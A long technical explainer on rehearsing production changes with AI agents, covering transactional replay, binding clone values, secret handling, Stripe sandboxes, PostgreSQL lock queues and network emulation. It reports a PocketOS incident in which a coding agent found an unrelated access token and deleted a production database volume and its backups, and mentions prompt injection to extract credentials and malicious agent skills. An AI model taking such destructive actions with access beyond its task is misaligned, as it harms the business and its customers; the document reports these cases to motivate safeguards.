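Holding back every action would be impractical, because an agent often needs a real response before it can continue. Atomix, a system that Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe, treats actions differently depending on whether anyone can undo them:

| Kind of action | Example | While the agent works | If the task succeeds | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
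| Reversible | booking a hotel | runs immediately | the booking stands | Atomix cancels it |
| Bufferable | writing a local file | waits | Atomix writes the file | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | sending an email | waits | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The bookings happen immediately and return real confirmation numbers. For the email, the agent gets a placeholder response that the message is queued. When the agent has finished, Atomix closes the transaction to further actions and waits until no earlier task can still change the same records. If something the agent read has changed in the meantime, Atomix restarts the task. Otherwise, it sends the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings in reverse order and doesn't send the email.

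Mohammadi and colleagues tested systems on 500 emails that should not be sent, for reasons such as a failed task or a change to the data by another agent. They also tested 500 valid emails, which every system sent.

| Method | Invalid emails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| Returning to a saved point and repeating | 200 |
| Atomix, with emails wrongly classified | 300 |
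| Atomix | 0 |

The saga's result is unsurprising, since a saga sends first and compensates later. Two other methods also sent no invalid emails, but they needed more custom code for each tool. Atomix's result depends on a developer classifying the email tool correctly.

On customer-service tasks with faults in 30% of tool calls, Atomix finished 57% with no leftover errors, compared with 53% for returning to a saved point and at most 7% for the other methods. With 30 tasks per method, the top two are effectively tied. These runs used GPT-4.1, an older model, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the success rates.

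Atomix can't send several emails as one unit. It sends them one after another, so if the mail server fails permanently after 180 emails, the task remains partly committed. Atomix then stops and records which emails were sent and which failed. This record contains the same information as the shop's table, and is probably the best that software outside the mail server can provide. Atomix caused no duplicates in 200 small crash tests, but the tests used a local database on a single machine, so they don't show what happens with a mail server that can't recognise a repeat.

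During a replay, the shop could run the bucket and webhook steps immediately and hold the emails until every other step had succeeded. No later step needs a response from the mail server, so a placeholder response is enough.

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, propose a more general version. They define an agentic transaction as a limited series of interactions between an agent and its environment that commits only if the result meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system undoes or compensates for the transaction's effects. They adapt the four standard database guarantees: a transaction takes effect as a whole, leaves a valid result, doesn't interfere with others running at the same time, and survives a crash. Two runs may take different steps as long as each result is valid.

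Their prototype works in cycles of exploring, acting and checking, and repeats a cycle if its check fails. On 104 data-analysis tasks, it scored 74.6% with Qwen3.5, compared with 64.0% for the same model in Claude Code. Leaving failed attempts in the workspace and the agent's memory lowered the score from 90.0% to 78.3% in one group of tasks. But nobody outside the system sees the intermediate results of a data analysis, so these tests don't show how well the system would compensate for a payment or an email.

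### Rehearsing an effect that was only simulated

On Monday, the program that stored the shop's emails instead of sending them accepted each one immediately. The engineers could check the recipients, wording, amounts and number of messages. These checks are useful because a wrong amount in a stored email would also have been wrong in a real one. But the program's replies always arrived, so the code that handles timeouts never ran.

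Li's simulated services can lose a request, carry it out but lose the reply, delay it, deliver it twice, or carry out only half of a batch. The shop could add such faults to its stand-in, stop the program after 180 emails and restart it. Afterwards, the shop should find 317 customers with one voucher each, and at most one customer with two copies of the email. If it finds 497 stored emails, it has found the 900-euro mistake without losing the money.

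This tests the shop's software well, but not the provider's. An engineer programmed the stand-in to recognise repeated keys, but the real service may keep them for a shorter time or ignore them. To find out how the real service handles them, the shop has to rely on the provider's documentation, or on the provider's test service if that follows the same rules. The shop could also send the first few real emails to its own employees.

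### Results that differ on each run

Some operations produce a new result each time they run, such as a generated identifier, the current date or a random choice. The trace contains Monday's results, and the shop has to decide whether to reuse them on Wednesday.

| Value | Wednesday's first run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket's identifier | use the new one from the cloud provider | Monday's bucket is in the test account |
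| Voucher codes | generate new ones | Monday's codes are in test logs, and production has no record of them |
| Expiry date, "30 days from today" | compute it again | customers should get the full 30 days |
| Random choice of 50 customers for a trial run | reuse Monday's choice, then check each customer | the engineers approved those 50 people |
| Email text that the agent wrote | reuse it | a model may write something different, which nobody has reviewed |

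The replay should generate new values on production for anything that depends only on the environment or the time. If the engineers examined and approved a value, the replay should keep it or show them the new one before it takes effect.

When the program restarts on production, however, it should reuse any value that Wednesday's run has already produced. If it crashes on Wednesday night and resumes on Thursday, recomputing the expiry date would give 137 customers an extra day, and generating new voucher codes would bring back the risk of paying twice. The program should therefore save each value before the first action that uses it. If it saved a voucher code only after sending the email, a crash in between would lose the shop's only copy.

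## Secrets, identifiers and addresses that differ between environments

Monday's trace contains many values that are correct only on the clone. The agent logged in with the clone's password, created its bucket in a test account, and connected programs to servers that production doesn't use. Repeating these values on production can go wrong in several ways:

| Value in Monday's trace | Result of a literal replay on production |
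|---|---|
| Password for the clone's database | The login fails |
| Host name of the clone's database | The scripts go to the clone again, and production stays as it was |
| Identifier of the test bucket | The order program can't reach the bucket, or it stores its files in the test account |
| Number of the test cloud account, in an access rule | The rule admits programs from the test account and excludes production's |
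| Certificate for the clone's web address | Customers' browsers refuse to connect |
| Secret of the test webhook | The shop rejects genuine messages about payments |
| Number of a customer the agent created for a test | The command may change a real customer's record |

The case in the last row can happen because a cloned database numbers new records from the same point as production. If the newest customer at the time of the copy was number 90,000, the agent's test customer becomes 90,001 on the clone, and the next real customer becomes 90,001 on production. Replaying a command to delete customer 90,001 would then delete a real person's account without raising an error.

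### Wrong values that cause no error

A mismatched bucket identifier usually causes an error that is easy to notice. The replay creates a new bucket on production with a new identifier, but the next recorded command, which gives the order program access, still contains the identifier of Monday's test bucket. Production's credentials have no rights in the test account, so the command fails and the replay stops.

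The webhook causes more trouble. The payment provider issues a new secret on Wednesday, but the replay writes Monday's secret into production's settings, and every command succeeds. The provider signs each message with a code that it computes from the text and the new secret. The shop computes the code with Monday's secret, gets a different result, and rejects the message, so orders stay marked as unpaid after customers have paid.

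According to Stripe's *Manage webhook endpoints*, a wrong secret is the most common cause of failed signature checks on Stripe messages. Stripe resends undelivered messages for up to three days, so if an engineer corrects the secret within that time, most of the missed messages will still arrive. After that, the shop has to fetch them itself, and Stripe lists only those from the last 30 days.

The worst case is a value from the clone that also works in production, because no error reveals the mistake. Suppose a replay copies the name of the clone's test bucket into production's order program, and the bucket accepts files from all of the company's accounts. The program stores its files there, and a test that saves a file and reads it back passes. Two weeks later, someone deletes the clone and its bucket, and the shop loses the files. The check after a replay therefore has to look at where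 the file went, as well as whether the program could save it.

### Binding

Binding means filling in a named placeholder with the value that belongs to one environment. For a trace, it takes four steps:

1. Find the values that may be specific to the clone.
2. Replace each with a name, so that "shop-orders-7f3a" becomes "order_bucket".
3. Record which production object corresponds to each object on the clone.
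4. Fill in production's values during the replay, and fill in secrets only at the moment of use, where no language model can read them.

Ordinary code can do much of the first step. If a value first appears in a response and later in a command, as the bucket's identifier does, the rehearsal probably created it. The shop also knows the clone's host names and account numbers and can search for them. Many keys have a recognizable prefix.

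A language model can look for the rest. *ALLOY* (2025), a system that turns demonstrations into reusable workflows, uses a model to replace web addresses, exact identifiers and names with placeholders. The model also lists where each value occurred and gives one to three examples of it. An example of a secret would be another copy of that secret, so the shop should remove secrets with ordinary code before a model processes the trace.

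Comparing several recordings is another option. *Environment Maps* (2026) groups recorded actions that differ only in specific values, turns each group into a template, and keeps a list of the values it observed. The shop has only one trace, but it could rehearse the change on two clones and compare the traces. An identifier that differs between them needs a placeholder. This comparison would miss the test account's number, which is the same on both clones, and flag voucher codes, which differ on every run regardless of environment.

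### Mapping clone objects to production objects

The map for the shop might begin like this:

| Name | On the clone | On production | When production's value is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| database_host | the clone's server | production's server | before the replay |
| order_bucket | shop-orders-7f3a | a new bucket | after step 1 creates it |
| payment_webhook | an endpoint in the test service | an endpoint in the live service | after step 5 registers it |
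| webhook_secret | an entry in the clone's secret store | an entry in production's secret store | after step 5 registers the webhook |
| customer_4127 | customer 4127 | customer 4127 | already known, because the clone copied this customer |

The replay software adds entries as it runs and saves each one before the next step. If a name has no production value, the replay should stop, because using the clone's value would bring back the silent errors. A final search of each completed command for anything in the clone column takes little compute and catches values that the first step missed. The search should skip entries that are meant to be the same in both environments, such as customer 4127.

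The map is simpler when an object can have the same identifier in both environments. Stripe's *Go-live checklist* recommends this for products, coupons and similar objects, which a company must recreate in live mode because the test versions don't work there. If the 5-euro credit were a Stripe coupon, the shop could give it the same identifier in both environments, and the commands that use it wouldn't need to change.

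### Adding secrets outside the model's view

A secret that enters a model's context can end up in conversation histories, logs and generated code. An attacker can also obtain it through prompt injection, by placing instructions in text that the agent reads. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which the agent's code ran in the same container as its credentials, so an attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment.

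Anthropic solved this by making the credentials unreachable from that container. For code repositories, the system uses an access token while it sets up the sandbox, and the agent can then send and receive code without handling the token. For other services, the agent sends its request to a proxy, which takes the credential from a vault and makes the call. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* mentions a variant from the hosting company Vercel, in which a firewall adds credentials as requests leave the sandbox.

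Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a vault of this kind sold by their employer, Corvic AI. The agent's code names a connector, such as "GitHub", and software outside the sandbox adds the credential to requests to that connector's host. A test request to GitHub succeeded although the code contained no credential. The researchers found no secrets in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or at 12 common file locations. They also sent requests to three services that return whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained the credential.

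All 16 checks had the expected result, but this was a small test of the company's own product, and it didn't cover redirects, which could send a request to a different host. Tying each credential to one host also helps during a replay. If a command still contains a clone's address, the proxy adds no production credential, and a service that requires one will refuse the request.

A proxy protects secrets in outgoing requests, but the webhook's new secret arrives in a response. The replay software should therefore save it directly to production's secret store and write only the secret's name in the new trace.

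A central store is also an attractive target. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the hosting company Railway in October 2026. The attacker obtained and decrypted stored variables (settings that often contain programs' secrets) from up to 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000. Keeping secrets away from the model is still worthwhile, but the shop also needs to be able to replace all of them quickly.

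### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer who sees "payment_key" instead of the key itself can check which step uses the key and which host receives it, but not whether the stored value is current, belongs to the right account or has the necessary permissions.

In one of Kenney and colleagues' tests, a connector for an economic data service had the right name and host, but the vault put the key in the request's header, while the service expected it in the web address. The request failed without revealing the key. A reviewer who checked only the connector's name would have approved it, but a harmless trial request would have exposed the mistake. The shop could test its own key by requesting the name of the payment account. That would show that the key works and whose account it opens, but not whether the key is allowed to register a webhook.

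A secret's prefix can also show which environment it belongs to. According to Stripe's *API keys*, secret keys start with "sk_test_" in a sandbox and "sk_live_" in live mode, so the secret store could show reviewers the prefix and hide the rest. This doesn't work for webhook secrets, because those from Stripe's command-line tool and those from its website both start with "whsec_" but aren't interchangeable.

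Identifiers and addresses are rarely secret, so the reviewer should see their values next to the names. If the replay is started with the clone's map selected, every command will go to the clone, and a reviewer who sees only the names won't notice because they will all look right.

### Secrets in traces, plans and state files

A program may print a password even if nobody types one into a command, and the trace then records it in the response. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. They found credential leaks in 520, of which 83 were malicious. Among the vulnerabilities developers introduced by accident, 73.5% came from printing information for debugging. Agent software typically passes printed output to the model, so debugging output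 that only a developer used to see now enters the model's context.

If production's secret turns up in a trace, the shop has to replace the secret as well as delete it from the trace, because other copies may exist. Chen and colleagues found that credentials which developers had removed from 107 original repositories survived in more than 50 independent copies.

Like its saved plans, Terraform's state file stores secrets as readable text when it is kept on an engineer's own computer. According to HashiCorp's *Manage sensitive data in your configuration*, marking a value as "sensitive" hides it in Terraform's normal output but leaves it in both files. Some commands still print it in full.

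The current remedy is to mark the value as "ephemeral", which Terraform has supported since version 1.10. Terraform uses an ephemeral value while it runs and omits it from both files. Version 1.11 added write-only arguments, settings that Terraform passes to a resource without storing them. This example puts the webhook's secret into Amazon's secret store:

```
variable "webhook_secret" {
  type      = string
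  sensitive = true
  ephemeral = true
}

resource "aws_secretsmanager_secret_version" "webhook" {
  secret_id                = aws_secretsmanager_secret.webhook.id
  secret_string_wo         = var.webhook_secret
  secret_string_wo_version = 1
}
```

Terraform doesn't store the secret, so it can't detect when the value changes. HashiCorp's *Use write-only arguments* explains that Terraform checks the version number on the last line instead. To replace the secret, an engineer supplies a new value and raises the number to 2. If the engineer forgets to raise it, production keeps the old secret and the plan shows no change.

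The plan shows the reviewer only the new version number. HashiCorp's *Resources* adds that a write-only value can change between the time Terraform makes a plan and the time it applies it. An engineer could therefore approve a plan made with the right secret, and Terraform could apply it with the wrong one. The shop needs to test the webhook after the change, because the plan can't show whether the secret is correct.

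These features also depend on each plug-in. A write-only argument protects a secret that Terraform sends, but the payment provider generates the webhook's secret and returns it. If the plug-in treats the returned secret as an ordinary property of the webhook, Terraform writes it to the state file. The shop could avoid this by registering the webhook with a script that saves the secret directly to the secret store. HashiCorp's *Ephemeral values in Terraform* still advises treating the whole state file as sensitive.

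### Credentials with different permissions

Terraform can produce different plans from the same configuration and resources when it runs with different credentials. Some cloud services answer an unauthorized request with "not found" instead of "forbidden" to avoid revealing whether a resource exists. HashiCorp explains that if Terraform's credential can create a resource on such a service but not read it, Terraform creates it once and then plans to create it again on later runs.

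In the shop, Wednesday's run would create the bucket successfully. When an engineer computes a plan for an unrelated change on Thursday, Terraform can't find the bucket and proposes a new one. The cloud provider generates the end of the bucket's name, so the second creation also succeeds. The access rule refers to whichever bucket Terraform created last, so the order program may lose access to Wednesday's files.

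A missing or incorrect token can also lead Terraform to plan the creation of resources that have existed for years. HashiCorp describes this happening with the plug-in that manages its own cloud service. The plan lists the objects as ones that "have changed outside of Terraform" and includes steps to create them, just as it would after real drift. Before a reviewer approves creating something that should already exist, they should check whether the credential can read it. The fix is to grant the missing permission and, if necessary, link the existing resource to the state file again.

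The rehearsal won't reveal missing permissions if the agent had administrator rights on the clone. Database script V041, for example, installs an extension, which an administrator can do but production's deployment account may not be able to. The clone should have its own credential with the same permissions as the one that will carry out the replay.

A production credential with more permissions than the test credential is more dangerous than one with fewer. Suppose the agent tried to delete some old buckets on Monday, and the test account refused. A literal replay that includes failed commands would try the deletion again in production on Wednesday, and the more powerful credential might allow it. Whoever replays the trace therefore has to remove the refused commands first.

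### Live credentials in a clone

If an agent working on a clone can use production credentials, the clone is effectively part of production. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database this way in April 2026. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, an environment for testing changes before release. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Cursor.

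The agent ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent used a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database and its backups. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy, and its customers had no record of bookings for people who arrived to collect cars.

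In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's computer and deleted a production volume. Railway later recovered the data. The token gave access to the whole account. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab says that Railway offered tokens limited to one project, while conceding that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

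When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what caused the action. But a token that worked only in staging would have prevented the deletion from affecting production. This protection doesn't depend on how careful the model is, so it remains useful with newer models. Railway has since changed its interface so that deletions requested by programs take effect after 48 hours and can be undone until then.

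Fast cloning makes it easier to copy live credentials by accident. A forked container includes any keys the original program has loaded into memory, and a cloned database includes any access tokens in its tables. The copied programs may also immediately resume work such as sending emails that were waiting in the shop's database. The clone should therefore start without network access. The shop can then replace the copied credentials, restart the programs to load the new ones, and open only the connections that the rehearsal needs.

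The services that accept the credentials can provide a second barrier. Stripe lets companies restrict a key to requests from certain network addresses. If a live key ends up on a clone with a different address, Stripe blocks requests made with it and notifies the company. For keys that a company marks as belonging to an AI agent, Stripe also requires a person to approve sensitive actions, which by default include refunds and payouts.

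### Test and live modes at a payment provider

Stripe's sandboxes are almost completely separate from production. Each has its own keys, and sandbox objects can't be used in production or vice versa, so a test product can't be part of a real payment. An agent with only a sandbox key can't charge anyone. According to Stripe's *Sandboxes*, a coding agent can create an anonymous sandbox with working keys without access to any company account.

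Stripe's older test mode shares some settings with live mode. Stripe's *Testing use cases* warns that changing a setting in test mode may also change it for real payments. The shop should use one of the newer sandboxes, which have separate settings.

Separating the environments makes the rehearsal less realistic, as does masking customers' personal data. Sandbox payments never reach a bank, and Stripe's identity service performs no checks there. Stripe doesn't email customers from a sandbox by default, and real disputes and some payment methods involve extra steps. Sandboxes are also unsuitable for load tests, which measure how a system performs under heavy traffic.

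Settings can also diverge. Stripe's *Sandbox settings* explains that a company can copy its live settings when it creates a sandbox, but Stripe doesn't keep the two synchronized. A sandbox created last spring may therefore differ from live mode in ways nobody chose, so the shop would do better to create a new one for each important rehearsal.

Finally, switching from test to live values can introduce mistakes. Stripe recommends that developers first remove every key from their code and supply the sandbox key through a secret store. If the program still works, they only have to replace the stored key with the live one. This tests how the program gets its key before any real money is involved.

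The live values remain untested until production uses them. Stripe prohibits testing in live mode with real card details, so the shop's engineers can't check the webhook by buying something with their own card. They have to watch the first real payments on Wednesday and confirm that the shop accepts Stripe's messages about them.

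## What must match for a rehearsal to predict production

When the shop's engineers approve Monday's change, they rely on an argument:

1. The change worked on the clone.
2. The clone and production agree in every respect that affects the outcome.
3. Therefore, the change will work on production.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The trace is good evidence for the first. The second is harder to establish, because a clone without customers differs from production by design. But the two only have to agree on whatever affects the outcome in question, and "the change will work" covers several different outcomes:

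| Conclusion | What must match | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| The command is valid | Software versions, extensions, names of tables and columns, permissions | Number of rows, traffic, hardware |
| The data end up right | The values that the change reads, including odd ones, and the programs that write at the same time | Hardware, and any values the change never reads |
| It finishes in time | Number of rows and how they are spread, hardware, competing work | The wording of names and addresses |
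| It doesn't block users | The other queries running at that moment and how long they take | Most of the data |
| Other machines stay unharmed | The number of servers, their settings and the work each one does | Customers' details |
| Outside parties respond as expected | The other company's live rules, limits and delays | Anything that company never sees |

Monday's rehearsal is strong evidence for the first conclusion, fairly strong evidence for the second, and weaker evidence for the third. It is hardly evidence for the last three, because the clone had one database server, no customers, and stand-ins for other companies. Even where the clone matched production on Monday, state drift can make them differ later.

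### Empty, masked and uneven data

A database copy with the right tables and no data is enough to test whether most commands are valid. GeekRadar's *The new AWS Amplify gives every preview a database* (2026) describes an Amazon hosting service that creates a PostgreSQL database with the app's table structure and no rows for each branch of the app's code. If script V041 misspelled the name of the orders table, it would fail there as it would on production.

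But such a copy can't show whether the data end up right. On an empty orders table, V042 fills no rows, and V043 always succeeds because there are no rows with an empty region. GeekRadar's example is a ticket shop that wants to let customers switch seats after paying. The database needs a second booking to test whether the program offers seats that other customers have already bought. Two invented bookings are enough to test that logic, but they are little help in predicting how long a change to two million bookings would take.

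A rehearsal can use masked data, in which invented details replace customers' personal ones, but the values that the change reads must stay realistic. V042 reads only the delivery city, so the names, streets and email addresses on the clone can be false. If the masking software also replaced each city with one from a list of large towns, every address would match a region and the agent would find nobody who needed a credit. Names like "Orléans" would then first cause trouble on production. Masking can also cause failures that production wouldn't have. If every customer gets the same false email address, a rule that email addresses must be unique will reject the duplicates.

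A query's speed depends on how the data are distributed as well as how much there is. *Your biggest tenant runs someone else's plan* (Marek, 2026) describes loading production's statistics into empty databases to see how PostgreSQL would run each query. One query seemed to need little work, with an estimated result of one row, but on production it read thousands of blocks to return about eight rows. The app's client organizations shared one database, and one was far larger than the others. PostgreSQL had chosen a method that suited the small clients and kept using it for the large one as long as the connection stayed open. An engineer who ran the query by hand would see PostgreSQL choose a different method. To reproduce the problem, a clone would need both the large client and a connection that had already served small ones.

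### Dropping 128 rows or 5.1 tebibytes

PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) presents a benchmark in which language models change live PostgreSQL databases. In one scenario, the task is to drop (delete) a table. Dropping it takes milliseconds on a lab copy with 128 rows, but the production table occupies 5.1 tebibytes, and dropping it can stall the standby, a second server that continuously replicates the main one.

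The stall occurs because the standby reads the primary's log of changes and applies them one at a time, in order. PostgreSQL normally stores a large table in files of one gibibyte, so this table fills more than 5,200 of them. While the standby deletes those files, or waits for a query that is still reading the table, it can't apply later changes, so anyone who reads from it gets old data.

The shop's clone has all 40 million orders, so rehearsing on it avoids the mistake of testing on 128 rows. But the time to drop a table on a copy-on-write clone may be misleading, because the clone may only have to discard pointers to blocks that production still uses. The time to fill the region column is a better guide, since the clone has to write new data. How well it predicts production still depends on whether the two have similar disks and processors and on how busy production is.

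### A short command behind a long report

Adding the region column takes almost no time on the clone, whatever the size of the table, but on production it could make the shop unusable for 15 minutes.

To alter a table, PostgreSQL needs an exclusive lock, which nobody else can share, even to read. *All your GUCs in a row lock timeout*, an article on PostgreSQL's settings, explains how the database hands out locks. It compares each new request with the locks that other sessions already hold and also with the requests that are already waiting. If the new request conflicts with either, it joins the queue. This keeps a steady stream of readers from delaying a writer forever, but it also means that one waiting command can block everyone who arrives after it:

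| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | An accountant starts a 20-minute report on the orders table | The report runs |
| 14:05 | The replay tries to add the column | It waits for the report to finish |
| 14:06 | A customer opens an order | The page waits behind the replay |
| 14:20 | The report finishes | PostgreSQL adds the column within milliseconds, and the customer's page loads |

Two readers can share a table, so the customer's page could have loaded at 14:06 if the replay had not been waiting. In the article's example, the command that blocked everyone would have taken 11 milliseconds to run. Nobody was running reports on the clone, so Monday's trace shows the 11 milliseconds but no queue.

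The recruitment platform Handshake describes a similar case in *PostgreSQL and lock queue*. Its engineers wanted to link a new table to the existing users table. The new table was empty, so the command had nothing to check and was very quick, but it still had to queue for a lock on the users table.

### Lock timeouts

A lock timeout limits how long a command waits for a lock:

```sql
SET lock_timeout = '2s';
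ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN region text;
```

If the report is still running after two seconds, the second command fails and the customers waiting behind it can continue. Xata's *Schema changes and the Postgres lock queue* points out that PostgreSQL doesn't retry the command automatically, so the replay software has to wait briefly and run it again. This is one of the few errors after which an automatic retry is safe, because the failed command changed nothing. If several attempts fail, an engineer can look for the report that is blocking the command. PostgreSQL's log can identify it, but by default only after a wait of one second, so a shorter timeout leaves no record of what caused the delay.

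Engineers usually choose between one and three seconds. Even experienced engineers can easily overlook the problem. In *Zero-downtime Postgres schema migrations need this*, Samokhvalov (2021) recalls dozens of busy projects whose database engineers thought they knew what they were doing until they ran into it.

The two-second timeout applies to each lock separately, so a replayed transaction with five such commands can wait almost ten seconds in total, and if the fifth fails, PostgreSQL also undoes the other four. PostgreSQL can build an index while customers keep using the table, but the build spends much of its time waiting for older transactions, so the timeout may cancel it and leave behind an unusable index that someone has to find and remove. The shop may well want an index to sort orders by region, and it should turn the timeout off while building it.

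The most important limitation of a lock timeout is that it restricts only how long a command waits for its lock, not how long the command then holds it. A command that rewrites a whole table could get its lock in under a millisecond and hold it for an hour.

### Constraints without an immediate scan

Step 4, which forbids empty regions, is a command of this kind. Script V043 takes an exclusive lock on the orders table and holds it while PostgreSQL checks all 40 million rows. If the check took 25 seconds on the clone, and production gets 60 requests a second that use the table, the same check would hold up 1,500 requests in production.

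A reviewer can easily miss this. In PostgresAI's tests, the model GLM-5.3 approved a change of the same type after a fast, successful test on a compact table, despite the danger from the lock.

PostgreSQL lets engineers divide the work. They first add the rule as "not valid", which means that PostgreSQL applies it to new and changed rows but doesn't scan the old ones. A later command does the scan under a weaker lock that lets customers keep ordering. For the shop, three scripts would replace V043:

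```sql
-- V043: applies to new and changed rows, so the lock is brief
ALTER TABLE orders ADD CONSTRAINT region_present
  CHECK (region IS NOT NULL) NOT VALID;

-- V044: scans the old rows while customers keep ordering
ALTER TABLE orders VALIDATE CONSTRAINT region_present;

-- V045: relies on V044's result, so it needs no second scan
ALTER TABLE orders ALTER COLUMN region SET NOT NULL;
```

Each script needs its own transaction, because PostgreSQL holds locks until a transaction ends. V043 and V045 still need a lock timeout. They hold their exclusive locks only briefly, but they can get stuck waiting for the accountant's report to finish, like the command that adds the column. As before, the new order program must be running everywhere before V043 runs.

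The shop could have found the queue on Monday by starting a slow report on the clone, running the script, and then trying to open an order. If the page had hung for more than a few seconds, that would have shown that the script lacked a lock timeout. This test works because the queue depends on one long query, which is easy to imitate without thousands of customers. PostgresAI keeps other queries running throughout its benchmark for the same reason.

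### Indexes and settings on other servers

Suppose accountants run their monthly reports on a production standby, and only those reports use the index on order date. PostgreSQL counts index use separately on each server, so the count for this index on the primary is zero.

An agent trying to save space might therefore drop the index. The standby repeats every change on the primary, so it loses the index too, and the monthly report has to read the entire orders table. Grok 4.7 made this mistake in PostgresAI's benchmark. A clone with only a primary would still pass all its tests. Even a clone with a standby would reveal the problem only if someone ran the monthly report there. It's simpler to read the counts on every production server, over a period long enough to include the report.

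Other problems between servers come from settings alone, and a clone with two servers can reveal them without any copied traffic. PostgresAI gives two examples:

- One setting determines how much room PostgreSQL reserves for locks. If an engineer raises it on the primary first, the standby stops applying changes until it restarts with a value at least as high.
- Another setting lists the standbys that must confirm each write. If the list contains a name that matches no server, the primary waits for a confirmation that never comes, and writes hang.

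### Five thousand idle connections

Programs often keep idle database connections open to save the time of reconnecting. These connections can determine whether a change works, even though it seems reasonable to leave them out of a rehearsal.

PostgresAI's *The hidden costs of CREATE TEMP TABLE* (2026) tested programs that create a small temporary table in every transaction and drop it at the end. Whenever the structure of a database changes, PostgreSQL puts messages into a small shared queue so that all its sessions discard outdated information. Each session has to read every message, even if it is idle. Creating and dropping one two-column table produced 132 messages.

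At 132 messages per transaction, a target of 500 transactions a second would produce 66,000 messages a second. With 5,000 idle sessions each reading every message, PostgreSQL would have to handle 330 million reads a second. The database completed only 127 transactions a second in one run and 249 in another.

Without idle sessions, the database had handled 3,783 transactions of the same kind per second on a machine with 16 virtual processors. An engineer who rehearsed only that case would have concluded that the database could handle more than seven times the target. The queue accounted for less than 1% of the samples in that test, so the engineer would not have foreseen the later problem even by examining the clone closely.

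Idle connections are easy to imitate because they do nothing. If the shop's production database normally has 5,000 of them, the engineers can open 5,000 on the clone before measuring. They should also repeat the measurement, since the two runs with idle connections differed by a factor of two.

### Other companies' test services

A payment provider's test service gives good evidence that the shop's requests have the right form, but it is a poor guide to speed and volume and can mislead in both directions. According to Stripe's *Rate limits*, a company can normally send 100 requests a second in live mode but only 25 in a sandbox. If the shop's new order program sends 40 requests a second, spread over several kinds of operation, it would fail in the sandbox but could work on production.

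The sandbox can also make a program look faster than it is. In live mode, Stripe sends a charge to a payment gateway and waits for the answer. In the sandbox, Stripe only simulates this request, so the delay is very different. An order program with a two-second timeout might never reach it in a rehearsal but regularly reach it with real payments.

For load tests, Stripe recommends that companies build their own stand-in and make it pause for as long as real requests have taken. Checkout.com, another payment provider, gives similar advice in *Can I use the sandbox environment for load testing*. The shop already has these timings because its production system makes real payments every day.

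### The edge of an emulated network

The shop's engineers know that their clone lacks a standby. In a large computer network, it's much harder to tell which missing parts matter, because a change on one device can affect another several devices away.

Microsoft built CrystalNet, one of the best-known systems for rehearsing network changes. It emulates a network using the devices' real firmware and production configurations, and engineers work on it with the same tools they use on the real network (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017). Microsoft used it to practise moving the networks between its data centres to a new design while customers' traffic kept flowing. The rehearsals exposed several bugs in the tools and scripts, and the real migration caused no incidents. The engineers also credited the practice for the absence of typing errors.

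Emulating every device would cost too much, so CrystalNet calculates a boundary and emulates only the devices inside it. It assumes that the change being tested can't affect the others in a way that matters. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, found that this boundary didn't suit its network. *Crescent* (Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about three years of the company's incidents and concluded that CrystalNet's method could miss roughly 60% of those caused by changes.

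A rehearsal must emulate more than the device being changed, as an incident at ByteDance shows. Each route in a large network carries a list of the networks it has passed through. A router that finds its own network in the list may treat the route as a loop and discard it. An engineer added the company's own network number to one such list. The changed device worked normally, and a second device, which distributes routes to the others, accepted the route and passed it on. Routers from a different manufacturer elsewhere in the network discarded it as a loop. To catch this, a rehearsal needs at least three devices, each running its manufacturer's own software.

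Gao and colleagues used the record of past incidents to choose which devices to emulate, instead of calculating the set for each change. More than 90% of the incidents caused by changes began on core devices, which connect the data centres, so their system, Crescent, always emulates all of those. It emulates only a sample of the devices inside data centres, because these have standard configurations and behave alike. The emulation covers less than 2% of the network's devices. But if a switch has an unusual configuration and isn't in the sample, Crescent won't reproduce its behaviour.

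Even an emulated device differs from the real one. Crescent has to rename its ports, remove an encryption command that would stop a routing protocol from working, and reduce the maximum packet size. A change to any of these would need a different test. The emulated network also has no customer traffic or physical cables, so it can't reproduce congestion or a failing device, though it can sometimes reveal the cause of congestion. In another incident, an engineer switched a group of connections off and on again, and one manufacturer's software silently deleted part of their configuration. All traffic then moved to a single link and overloaded it. Crescent would show the changed routes but not the overload.

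Crescent also tests for problems that a change causes only later. It regularly loads the latest production configurations and breaks an emulated link or device. In one case, this revealed a missing setting that would have caused a routing loop after a particular link failed, which a rehearsal without failures could not have found.

### Comparing a model with production every day

All these examples involve guesses about which differences matter, but Azure, Microsoft's cloud division, found a way to test the match directly. Tantsura's *The only constant in life is change* describes the emulator and the simulator that Azure uses before a network change. The emulator reproduces the devices' bugs, but it covers only part of a data centre and takes about an hour. The simulator, a mathematical model of how routers choose routes, takes minutes and covers up to 10,000 routers, enough for an entire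 region.

A mathematical model could easily be wrong about some manufacturer's software, so Azure compares it with production every day:

1. The simulator reads the current layout and configurations of the real network.
2. It calculates the routing table that each switch should have, which lists where the switch sends traffic for each destination.
3. Azure compares these with the actual routing tables on all its switches.

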